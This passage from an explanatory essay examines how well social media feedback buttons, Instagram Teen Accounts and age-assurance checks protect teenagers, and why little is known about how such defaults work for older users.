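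Buttons such as "not interested" can fall short for a different reason, because the feed keeps learning from everything else the user does. Meta says that pressing "Show Less" on a short video lowers its ranking score only temporarily. Suppose the sixteen-year-old's feed is 88% sad and pressing a similar button halves the weight on sad videos. Their share falls to 79%, but if she keeps watching as before, it returns to 88% after seven more rounds. This could explain why the teenagers in Bristol's interviews found that upsetting videos came back.

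Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's feedback buttons in 2022. Its researchers, Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky, used data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension. When a volunteer rejected a video, the extension sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, or none if the volunteer was in the comparison group. The researchers counted how many similar videos YouTube recommended afterwards.

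| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

YouTube replied that its controls do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. This policy is reasonable for political news but less so for someone recovering from an eating disorder, who may want to see no diet videos at all.

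Since September 2024, Meta has placed teenagers in Instagram Teen Accounts, which are private by default, restrict messages and sensitive content, and mute notifications overnight. In September 2025, Arturo Bejar, the former Meta engineering director who testified in New Mexico, published tests of 47 Instagram safety features with academics and child-safety groups. They judged that 30 were ineffective or no longer available, 9 worked with limitations, and 8 worked as advertised.

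Meta replied that the report misrepresented its tools, and that teenagers in these accounts saw less sensitive content, received less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. Both sides could be right, since a filter that a tester can get around may still reduce how much sensitive content the average teenager sees. Meta could measure this reduction by delaying the protections for a random group, though withholding a feature it believes keeps children safe would be hard to justify. It could more easily test stronger versions against the existing one.

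EPIC, an American privacy organisation, notes in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that many of the settlement's terms overlap with what Meta already claims to offer through Teen Accounts. It sees value in making those promises enforceable but objects that Meta can still use behavioural data to work out how to keep people on the app.

### Age checks

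A setting that applies only to children requires the company to know which users are children. Many children give a false date of birth, so companies turn to age assurance, which means checking documents or estimating age from a person's face or behaviour. Suppose 150 of 1,000 users are under 18, and age estimation correctly classifies 90% of children and 90% of adults. It will miss 15 children and wrongly restrict 85 adults, who may then have to show identification to regain full access.

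Age assurance requires companies to process more personal data, sometimes from the children the rules are meant to protect. EPIC supports it provided companies collect as little data as possible and delete it promptly. EPIC also proposes a rule that would reduce the need for age checks. By default, every user's feed would rely only on preferences they had expressed, and adults could opt in to a feed that used more of their behaviour. Only adults who opted in would need to prove their age.

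### Why so little is known about older users

Protective defaults for everyone would also reach older people, but there is hardly any evidence on how well they would work for this group. Companies could find out more easily than anyone else. Several companies in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said they often see age groups respond very differently to ranking changes. But A/B tests usually report an average, which can hide an effect on a small group.

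Another reason, according to *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025), is that designers set a recommender's goals and decide how to test it, while users mostly take part as subjects whose clicks the company counts. Even when engineers build recommenders for children or people with different cognitive abilities, they seldom involve those users directly in the design.

A tool that works for a teenager may not suit someone with memory loss. To use a "not interested" button, a man with memory loss has to notice that he keeps seeing the same kind of video, and he may not remember the earlier ones. If autoplay is turned off for him, he doesn't have to do anything, and it could stop a tablet from playing all night after he falls asleep. But a woman with a severe tremor may rely on autoplay because she finds it hard to press the screen.

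Trials with older people and their carers could show which defaults help and whom they inconvenience. As a cheaper first step, companies could publish the results of tests they have already run, broken down by age, with separate results for people over 65 and over 80.
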